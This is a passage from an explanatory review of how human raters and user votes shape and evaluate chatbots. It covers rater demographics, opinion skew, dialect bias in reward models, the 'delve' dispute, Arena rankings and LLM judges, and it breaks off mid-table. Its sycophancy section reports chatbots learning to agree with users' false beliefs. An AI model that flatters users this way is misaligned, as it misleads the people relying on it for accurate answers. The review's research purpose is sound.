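A skewed pool of raters adds to the problem. Suppose 70% of city people and 30% of villagers prefer A, and each group makes up half of the population, so half of the population prefers A. In a pool that is 80% city people, 62% of raters will choose A. With λ at 0.1, the chatbot will then give A 99% of the time.

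The formula also does not measure how much a choice matters to each rater. If the 70% only slightly prefer the joke and the 30% find it insulting, the gap is still 0.85. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the chatbot without a separate reward model but still trains it on the same kind of comparisons.

### Who the raters were

OpenAI published survey results for some of its early raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 21 raters answered, and the most common ethnicity and nationality were White and American. For InstructGPT, only 19 of about 40 raters answered, so each person accounts for about five percentage points in figures that researchers still quote. Ten of the 19 described themselves as Southeast Asian, six as White and two as Black. Only 17% gave their nationality as American, and none were 65 or older.

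OpenAI wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, but Ouyang and colleagues wrote that it could not legally hire by demographic criteria. Instead, it asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech. The other screening tests favoured applicants who agreed with the researchers.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for raters they had trained on, so individual habits made little difference. But all the raters had been recruited through the same two vendors and had passed the same screening, so the test could not detect a bias they shared.

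OpenAI published no such figures with its later models, and Coyne notes that technical reports often explain their choice of raters only partly or not at all. Researchers outside the companies mostly have to infer the raters' influence from the finished models.

### Whose opinions a trained model gives

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gave multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Similarity was scored from 0 to 1, with distant answers penalized more than close ones. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point question, a model that always gives the next option scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

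Some of the models had learned only from internet text, while others had also been through training on human feedback:

| Group of Americans | OpenAI base model (davinci) | OpenAI feedback-trained model (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base model (j1-grande) | AI21 feedback-trained model (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
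| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's feedback-trained model matched all four groups less well than the base model did, but the drop was about twice as large for very conservative people as for very liberal ones. AI21's models barely changed, and OpenAI's smallest feedback-trained model, text-ada-001, was slightly closer to conservatives than to liberals. Human feedback therefore doesn't push every model towards liberal opinions.

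Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models best matched the opinions of groups that resembled InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young and well educated. This suggests that raters influenced the models' opinions, but most of those raters were not American, so US survey groups are a rough guide to their views. OpenAI's instructions to raters and its screening of them could also have shifted the models' opinions in this direction. All nine models in the study matched people over 65 poorly, including those never trained on raters' feedback, so the lack of older raters can't be the whole explanation. Santurkar and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI has not disclosed who rated replies for the models it sold.

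The study gives clearer evidence that minority opinions disappear. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, even where Americans are divided. Its answers resembled the most common opinion among liberals and moderates, without the variety of views within those groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden 99% approval. The 70/30 calculation predicts this kind of exaggeration.

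### Choosing a model for other people

If raters' tastes differ, the choice of raters should change which chatbot looks best. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, and many of these conversations were about controversial subjects or personal values. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a sliding scale.

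The rankings differed by region. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, while a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings of the top ten models. Participants also chose their own conversation topics, and the topic affected the rankings.

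Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew raters at random from the US or UK participants, found the model those raters liked best, and checked how much other people liked it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. In the US data, 100 men made worse choices for the population than 100 people from a representative sample.

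When 100 White Americans chose, the average rating across the population was higher than when a representative sample chose, but people who were not White were worse off. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would prefer the all-White pool.

Even the most popular model in the US data had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but whichever model is chosen, most people get one they wouldn't have picked. Kirk and colleagues compared finished models, though, and did not train a chatbot on one group's ratings and test it on another group. That would show more directly how much of the raters' preferences training passes on to a model.

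### Reward models and African American English

Reward models are easier to test for bias than chatbots because they give every text a score. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They converted the texts into African American English, which they call African American Language, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. On average, the models picked the better reply four percentage points less often in the dialect, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

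When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored a refusal above a reply that gave a PIN if the exchange was in mainstream English, but did the reverse if the same exchange was in the dialect. The models also tended to score replies in mainstream English above replies in the dialect when the user had written in the dialect, so a chatbot trained with them would learn to avoid its users' way of speaking.

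It is less certain that reward models penalize the dialect itself. All 17 scored mainstream English higher than the converted versions, often by a wide margin. But speakers who checked one part of the conversion rated its naturalness at only 3 out of 5, so the low scores may reflect awkward writing. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no significant difference. That test also has a weakness, because the texts were not replies and the models had to score them without a prompt.

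The study doesn't show that raters caused the bias. In the test, the "better" reply was sometimes one that people had chosen and sometimes the one from a stronger model. As with classifiers, the bias could also come from pretraining. Comparing each reward model with the language model it started from would help separate the effect of raters from the effect of pretraining.

### The dispute over "delve"

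Chatbots overuse certain words, most famously "delve". A 2024 *Guardian* article argued that "delve" is common in Nigerian business English and that African raters had passed it on to ChatGPT. The argument has two parts: that feedback from raters causes the overuse, and that the raters' variety of English explains their preference.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before feedback training and one from after, continue about 10,000 medical abstracts. Per million words, the later version used "underscore" 125 times, up from four, and "nuanced" 51 times, up from 0.6. Feedback was not the only difference between the versions, but Juzek and Ward consider it the most plausible cause.

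They then asked 400 people from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines to choose between pairs of abstracts. The abstracts in each pair had similar content and length, but one contained more of the overused words. After the researchers removed careless participants, the rest chose the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

If that preference is real, training could greatly enlarge it. By the formula above, a 52.4% preference with λ at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the wordier style by 2.6. But the evidence for the preference is weaker than the main significance test suggests, because that test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. Juzek and Ward's other analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the result only 1.5 standard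 errors from an even split. Their earlier experiment, in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), found no overall preference among participants in India, who tended to reject abstracts that opened with "delve".

The second part of the argument has less support. The 2024 paper looked for 21 overused words in a collection of texts from different varieties of English and found no variety in which they were especially common. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked "delve into" in a much larger collection of online news. The phrase was most frequent in several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. The *Guardian*'s claim was about business English, so news articles don't directly test it. Asian raters, who made up about half of those in InstructGPT's survey,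 may also still have had an influence.

Evidence from other languages makes explanations based on English dialects less likely. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had an OpenAI model complete up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its words with the originals. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Nigerian English can't directly explain this overuse in Finnish or Korean, though a model could carry the pattern over from English.

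Juzek and Ward suggest other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived. Raters in a hurry may also treat sophisticated words as a sign of quality, especially when the subject is unfamiliar. An experiment could test these explanations by giving the same pairs to people from several countries and varying the time limit. If haste is the cause, replacing Nigerian raters with British ones would change little.

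The dispute also affects people who have never rated a chatbot. When the investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" was a sign of text written by ChatGPT, Nigerians and others objected that they had learned such words at school. Ugwuanyi argues that the *Guardian* article treated sounding African as an embarrassment, and did so on weak evidence.

### A preference for being agreed with

Recruiting a more varied pool helps only if the new raters have different preferences. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 55% of city raters and 55% of village raters prefer a reply that agrees with it to one that corrects it. In any mix of the two groups, 55% will still prefer the reply that agrees. With λ at 0.1, a chatbot that agreed half the time before training on these preferences would agree 88% of the time afterward.

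Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with users when they are wrong. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial chatbots (cited in Shapira and colleagues; Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk). They also analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's false belief. They can also overlook factual errors in a fluent reply, and some of their choices don't reflect a stable preference.

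Shapira and colleagues worked out when raters' choices make a chatbot more sycophantic. Only comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user matter. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply, then average across pairs. If the average is positive, a small amount of training will make the chatbot agree more often.

A majority of wins for agreement is not enough to make that average positive. Suppose there is one correcting reply and ten agreeing ones. Nine of the agreeing replies each beat the correction 55% of the time, and the tenth is so dangerous that it wins only 5% of the time. The average log-odds are

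(9 × 0.20 − 2.94) ÷ 10 = −0.11

Light training would therefore make the chatbot slightly less sycophantic, mainly by teaching it to avoid the dangerous reply. But once that reply is gone, heavier training only favours the other nine. With λ at 0.1, a chatbot that started out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 87% of the time. A developer who checked for sycophancy early in training could miss the problem.

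Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is by adding a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The corrections scored higher on the rest, so preference training does not always reduce accuracy.

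The scores also predicted behaviour. The researchers had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply was more often sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often sycophantic on the others.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result as little as possible, but they haven't tested that penalty. The method also requires software that can detect such replies, which is difficult when the belief or the agreement is only implied.

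Having people rate replies to someone else's prompts might also help. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, as PRISM's participants did, because the rater then has the same misconceptions as the user. Different raters would still share misconceptions that most people hold. Nobody seems to have tested this approach yet.

### Training with fewer human preferences

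Developers can avoid some of these biases by using a reward that doesn't depend on raters' judgments. For code or mathematics, a program can run tests or check a proof, and the chatbot gets no reward for agreeing with a user's mistake. If such a reward still favours wrong answers, the test has a fault that developers can look for. But no program can check whether a joke is a good response to the village comment.

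For questions like that, developers can have an AI model compare the replies, often using written rules. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this approach, since the rules don't have to reward agreement. But people still write the rules, and a model trained on human preferences may itself favour agreeable replies.

These methods have reduced the need for raters without replacing them. Coyne, writing in 2026, still calls RLHF the dominant way to align language models, and companies such as Mercor pay thousands of people to write and judge training examples. There seem to be no public figures on what share of a current chatbot's training depends on human preferences, and Juzek and Ward complain that all the major companies obscure how they collect feedback. Outsiders could still run Shapira and colleagues' test on reward models trained entirely on AI judgments, to see whether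 these models favour agreement less often than models trained on people's choices.

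## Can ratings and user studies be trusted to compare systems?

Developers still ask people to test chatbots, including those trained with few human preferences. Suppose the news site wants a chatbot that helps readers reply to comments, so it asks 1,000 volunteers to try two chatbots and choose the better one. The result also depends on the volunteers, who may be more interested in technology than most readers and may ask about football, although readers will mostly ask about insults. Volunteers can't penalize mistakes they don't notice, and some will pick whichever chatbot they think the company built.

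### Choosing who takes part

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tried to control who took part. For their HUMAINE project, they recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific to compare 28 chatbots. They aimed to fill 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics, such as Hispanic Americans or British people aged 55 and over.

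Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots for at least three rounds. They chose a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities. A statistical model gave each chatbot a general score and adjusted it for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers weighted these adjustments using census figures, a form of post-stratification.

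Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. Many of the lower-ranked ones were statistically indistinguishable. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

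The age groups still agreed on much of the order. If an age group's ranking were unrelated to the overall one, the average shift would be about nine places. Ranks can also exaggerate differences, because chatbots with nearly equal scores may swap places after a slight change in taste.

Participants declared a tie in 65% of judgments on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of judgments on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have been similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations seldom test safety. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 1% of conversations, 99% of the people who had one conversation with it would not see that advice. The ties are therefore weak evidence that the chatbots were equally safe.

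The researchers weighted by age, ethnicity and politics but not by gender or education, and they assumed that the three effects simply add up. Their check suggested that combinations of these traits sometimes matter, especially in the UK, but some combinations were rare, with only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK. The paper is also inconsistent about whether Gemini led on every quality or came behind a DeepSeek model on communication style.

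All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants. Their conclusion, that developers need demographically balanced samples, favours their employer. They have published the data, so other researchers can check the analysis.

### Votes from whoever turns up

Arena, the best-known ranking of chatbots, uses a much looser method. Anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. By June 2026, Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

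*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that these votes come from people who chose both to use the site and to vote. The voters are anonymous, so nobody outside the company can reweight their votes by age or politics. They also write their own prompts, so votes on a site popular with programmers would mostly measure how well models help programmers.

Arena removes one source of bias by hiding the models' names until after the vote. Knowing the source can change a judgment even when the text stays the same. The 2026 study *Label Over Logic?* reports that labeling a text as written by a person or by an AI biased people's judgments of faulty reasoning more than it biased language models' judgments.

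Companies can still tailor a model to the voters. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customized "to optimize for human preference" and had not made this clear enough (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could reach the top. The version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower (Willison, 2025).

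Arena has its own commercial interest. Arena's *FAQ* explains that it sells evaluations to AI companies and other customers, and that companies can test several unreleased models on the site under code names. A company can then pick the version with the highest score, which may be highest only by luck. If a company tested ten equally good versions, and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the top-scoring version would on average appear about 8 points better than it was.

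Voters' standards can also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For a given pair, the share of voters who called both replies bad rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. The rise appeared even when the same voter, identified by IP address, judged the same pair again. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024, so voters' higher standards hadn't changed which model they preferred.

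A company that compares this year's satisfaction scores with last year's could therefore conclude that an unchanged chatbot has got worse. It can guard against this by having people judge other unchanged models in the same period. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to correct for how harshly people judged each month, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Long replies and bold text

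Voters may reward the way a reply looks. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. When they looked only at formatting, a reply with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even chance into a 54% chance. The figure fell to 11% once they also accounted for length and vocabulary, because replies with a lot of bold text also tend to be long. More varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%.

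Both sites try to remove such effects with "style control", which has been Arena's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). The method adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula, then estimates how often each model would win if both replies had the same style. Suppose a model wins 55% of its votes (odds of 1.22 to 1) and its replies always have one standard deviation more bold text than its opponents' replies. Dividing the odds by 1.19 leaves 1.03 to 1, so the model would win only 51% of votes against replies in the same style.

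The correction can transform a ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues recorded these positions on Compar:IA's live site in July 2026:

| Model | Rank by votes alone | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

The researchers found no sign that the style-controlled ranking, which has GPT-5.3 at the top, measures capability better than the ranking by votes alone. Across 38 models, the ranking by votes alone had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.70 after they corrected for formatting and 0.64 after they also corrected for length and language. The small drop for formatting could be due to chance. The index didn't cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium.

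Correcting for style may not help, because style partly affects quality. Bold text can make an answer easier to use, and a longer answer may be more complete. Researchers would have to show people the same content with and without the formatting to separate these benefits from a superficial preference. Until someone does, publishing both the corrected and uncorrected rankings, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend, at least shows which positions depend on style.

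Changing what annotators are asked to do might also reduce their preference for longer replies. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing by chatbots, gave annotators detailed criteria and required them to justify every choice, and the longer reply won only 51% of the time. But role-playing replies are short and differ little in length, so the criteria may not explain this result.

### Errors that raters don't notice

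Style matters most when it keeps raters from noticing a mistake. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of Prolific workers rated the quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request was associated with the largest drop in quality ratings, and factual errors with a much smaller one.

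Even workers who were looking for specific errors seemed to rely on their general impression. The researchers paired some texts with the wrong request, which made the texts irrelevant but no less true, yet workers marked more factual errors in them. Asking more questions therefore doesn't guarantee more information. In a pilot for HUMAINE by Petrova and colleagues, participants rated chatbots on 30 scales but also didn't seem to distinguish between many of the scales.

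Hosking and colleagues then told models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the workers. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error. The workers generally missed factual errors, missing more in assertive replies and fewer in cautious ones. They also saw more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. A company that relied on the workers would have concluded that caution made its model less accurate.

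The researchers admit that their own annotations weren't strictly unbiased, and the models date from 2023. In July 2026, Arena reported broadly similar results from a much larger test, in which AI agents checked more than 2 million claims from replies that people had voted on. The agents judged 87% of the claims in ordinary chats to be true. Models that won more votes were only slightly more accurate, and most of the top models lost points when accuracy counted for more.

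This doesn't prove that voters missed the errors, because they may have noticed some and cared more about other qualities. Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%. Its accuracy score is the average truth of a reply's claims, so a reply with 18 true claims out of 20 would score lower than a reply whose only claim is true, even if the reader learned far more from the longer one. Arena relies on the votes to correct for this.

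### Studies of explanations and decision aids

User studies often test whether a system helps people make decisions. Suppose the toxicity classifier labels the "village genius" comment harmless and explains that it found no insulting words. The company wants to know whether such explanations help its moderators.

An easy test is to show people the explanation and ask them to guess the classifier's label. This is a proxy task, an easier substitute for the work the system is meant to support. Most people would guess correctly, but a moderator has to decide whether the label is right, and the explanation might only make a wrong label more convincing.

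Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of testing AI explanations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. In one online experiment, participants did a proxy task, predicting an AI system's decisions from its explanations. In another, they made the decisions themselves with the system's help. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the actual decision task. Participants' trust in the system and their preference for one type of explanation also did not predict how well they decided.

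Opinions are also easy to influence. If moderators use the classifier without explanations and then with them, most can guess that the researcher hopes the explanations will help, and some will politely say that they did. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for clues that reveal what the researcher hopes to find. Researchers can reduce the problem by randomly assigning each person to only one version and by counting correct decisions instead of asking for opinions.

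A study's choice of participants limits what it can show about other people. *How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) reviewed papers from 2016–2020 at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, and found that 73% of the findings came from Western participants, a group that makes up less than 12% of the world's population. Most participants also came from rich countries with highly educated populations. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed more than 200 user studies of AI explanations. Most had only Western participants but drew conclusions about people in general.

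Readers often can't judge how a study reached its final form. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (Oppenlaender, Abbas and Gadiraju, 2023) reviewed 171 articles that mentioned a pilot, usually a small trial before the main study. Many of the articles didn't report how many workers took part in the pilot or how much they were paid. Researchers use pilots to revise their tasks, and if they stop revising when participants give the answers they expected, the main study may look more convincing than it should.

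Only 14 of 703 crowdsourcing papers from leading NLP venues in 2015–2020 mentioned ethics review, according to figures that Kaushik and colleagues cite. Many of those papers needed workers only to label data, so they may not have counted as studies of people. But the same workers can both label data and be studied in one project, and under US rules an ethics board, not the researchers, must certify that a study of people is exempt from full review.

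### Experts as participants

Experts could catch some errors that crowdworkers miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists who judged answers about research papers devised their own tests and closely checked numbers, tables and mathematics. They also valued a system that admitted uncertainty, whereas Hosking's crowdworkers gave the least assertive replies the lowest ratings. Crowdworkers may lack the necessary knowledge or time. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers judged how well chatbots supported users' control over their own decisions. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect.

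Experts also ask different questions from other users. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied users of a chat service run by Scale, a company that sells data labelling. When medical professionals asked about medicine, 61% of their prompts were highly difficult, and many concerned surgery or serious psychiatric conditions. Other people asked more about sleep, exercise and skin problems. A model that answers these everyday questions well could still answer the medical professionals' questions badly.

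Professions also differed in which models they preferred, even after Gu and colleagues accounted for the topic. On coding tasks, software engineers favoured Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models more than other people did. The overall difference between professions is unlikely to be due to chance, since the test statistic was 393 and chance alone would give about 209. But the difference may be small, because with some 108,000 comparisons even a slight one can be significant. Engineers may also have preferred different models because they set harder problems, which accounting for topic doesn't rule out. Giving engineers and novices the same replies to judge would settle whether difficulty explains the difference.

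Arena has tried to use experts' questions without recruiting a separate panel. Its *Studying the Frontier* describes a ranking, launched in November 2025, that includes only the hardest prompts from expert users.

Expert judgments can produce steadier rankings. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough on Chatbot Arena. Rankings on MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were notably more robust. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the prompts both helped, but they didn't test them separately.

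As in Coyne's scheme, the news site should ask experts about the chatbot's legal advice and readers about its jokes.

### When a convenience sample is good enough

A convenience sample consists of whoever is easiest to recruit. It can still rank systems correctly when one is much better than the other. Suppose 70% of the site's volunteers are under 35, but only 30% of its readers are. If 60% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer chatbot A, the results are:

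- volunteers: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 45% = 55.5%
- readers: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45% = 49.5%

The company would choose A, although slightly more than half of its readers prefer B. As with the skewed pool of city annotators, the error is the 40-point excess of young people multiplied by the 15-point difference in preference, which gives six points.

If A instead won 75% of younger people and 60% of older people, the error would still be six points, but A would win 70.5% of volunteers and 64.5% of readers, so the company would make the right choice. A system that wins in every group will win whatever the mix. If the groups disagree, the winner's share among volunteers has to exceed 50% by more than the error for the choice to be right. A company that doesn't know the exact figures can use pessimistic guesses.

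Rankings of many models usually include both large gaps and near-ties. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes against a rival with the same style, while one with a 10-point lead should win only 51%. An error of six percentage points, like the one above, could reverse any lead of less than about 42 points. Huang and colleagues likewise found that a ranking's sensitivity to removing votes depends on the gaps between scores, though they searched for the most influential votes, and losing a few at random wouldn't necessarily change the winner. Still, a company shouldn't pay much more for the top model than for one just below it based on the ranking alone.

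Some evidence suggests that models rank in broadly the same order when the voters change. Zilinskas and colleagues compared 49 models that appeared on both Compar:IA and Arena, and found a correlation of 0.79 between the two rankings based on votes alone. Compar:IA's French voters and Arena's international ones could share a taste for bold text, which would raise the correlation. This is less of a concern for the correlation of 0.72 between Compar:IA's ranking and the Epoch index, which is based on benchmarks that don't depend on those votes.

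The calculation also assumes that the volunteers use the chatbots for the same purposes as the readers, and that the volunteers in each age group resemble the readers of that age. Most importantly, the volunteers must be able to tell which reply is better. If 80% of every age group prefers a confident reply that misstates the law to a cautious one that states it correctly, even a perfectly representative sample will favor the chatbot that misstates the law.

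## Can AI models take the place of human annotators?

Human annotators are slow and expensive, and they get tired, misread instructions and overlook mistakes. A language model could label all the news site's comments overnight and apply the same instructions to every one. Researchers call models that do this work LLM judges, and developers already use them to compare replies when training chatbots.

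The best argument for replacing human annotators is that a model only has to be as good as the next person the company would hire, and sometimes it is. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) cites research from 2023 in which ChatGPT outperformed crowdworkers at labelling text. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that when choosing between chatbot replies, GPT-4's choices were more closely related to a human labeller's than two experts' choices were to each other.

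### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned this standard into a statistical test. At least three people label 50 to 100 items, and the model labels the same items. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, check whether the model or the missing annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators.
3. Work out the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
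4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the model's lower cost. The researchers used 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Three of the five annotators labelled the "village genius" comment toxic. If we leave out one of the two who did not, that person agrees with only one of the remaining four annotators. A model that labels the comment toxic agrees with three of them, so it does better on this comment than the person we left out.

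The allowance can change the result. Suppose a model does better than a crowdworker on 10 of 100 comments, worse on 10 and equally well on 80. Each does at least as well as the other on 90% of the comments, so the model has no advantage. But the difference of zero is 2.2 standard errors below the limit of 0.1, so the model still counts as beating that crowdworker.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Two of the models couldn't process images. With plain instructions and no examples, the results were:

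| Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the star rating of a restaurant review | Crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
| Judge a review's sentiment about food, service and so on | Crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
| Answer questions about how articles frame climate change | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Rate the quality of prompts | Skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Say how two associated words are related | Crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
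| Assess chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Score features of skin lesions in images | Skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Describe abstract shapes | Crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |
| Rate summaries | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Compare two conversations with chatbots | Experts | 0 of 6 |

When the instructions included four labelled examples, some models also passed the test on summaries. No model passed it on the chatbot conversations with any kind of prompt. On skin lesions, every model passed for features that depend on colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

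*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to datasets in which different people label different items, as is common in crowdsourcing. It repeatedly draws three people's labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures whether agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.6, for example, disagreement may rise from 0.4 to 0.44, which lowers agreement to 0.56.

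The researchers tested 18 newer models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. The figure rose to 47% when each model could use its best prompt, though this gave it up to five chances to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. With the standard prompt, no model passed on the datasets about hate speech, persuasion or loneliness.

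One dataset consisted of small photographs, each with a known correct category out of ten. The average person categorized 94% of them correctly. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. For a task like this, the test seems to identify models that can safely replace people.

### When the model shares the majority's blind spot

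Both tests use the other annotators as the standard, so they are less reliable when most of those annotators are wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 comments, four city annotators missed all 100 sarcastic sneers at villagers and the fifth annotator caught them. Under the original test with ε at 0.1, two models would get these results:

| | Sarcastic comments caught | Annotators beaten | Result |
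|---|---|---|---|
| Model that misses all the sarcasm | 0% | 5 of 5 | Pass |
| Model that labels every comment correctly | 100% | 1 of 5 | Fail |

The better model disagrees with the majority on 10% of the comments, which is the whole allowance. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the highest possible score by always predicting the majority vote. Omar and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with the human annotators.

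A model can also pass the test for the whole pool of annotators but fail it for one group. On the 350 chatbot conversations in the DICES dataset, four models passed when Omar and colleagues drew labels from everyone. When they ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only one of the four passed for every group, and the other three failed for Latinx annotators. The test may have been stricter for that group, because it permits less loss when annotators within a group agree more. Homan and colleagues had found that Latine annotators were especially consistent with one another on such conversations.

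### Whose judgments a model reproduces

A company that uses one model as its only annotator gets that model's stable tendencies in every label, and asking the model again won't average them out. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tried to find out whose tendencies models share. They tested 23 open models on three tasks from the DEMO dataset, in which people rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale. Eleven of the models were base models, which only continue text, and the other 12 were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests.

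The researchers compared the probability a model gave each rating with the share of a group's annotators who chose it. In one example, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment that complained about men who make laws about women's bodies. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the men all chose 2 or 3, while two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5.

To preserve such differences, the distance measure adds up each rating's share cumulatively. For the women and one of Meta's Llama models, the figures are:

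| Share of ratings at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
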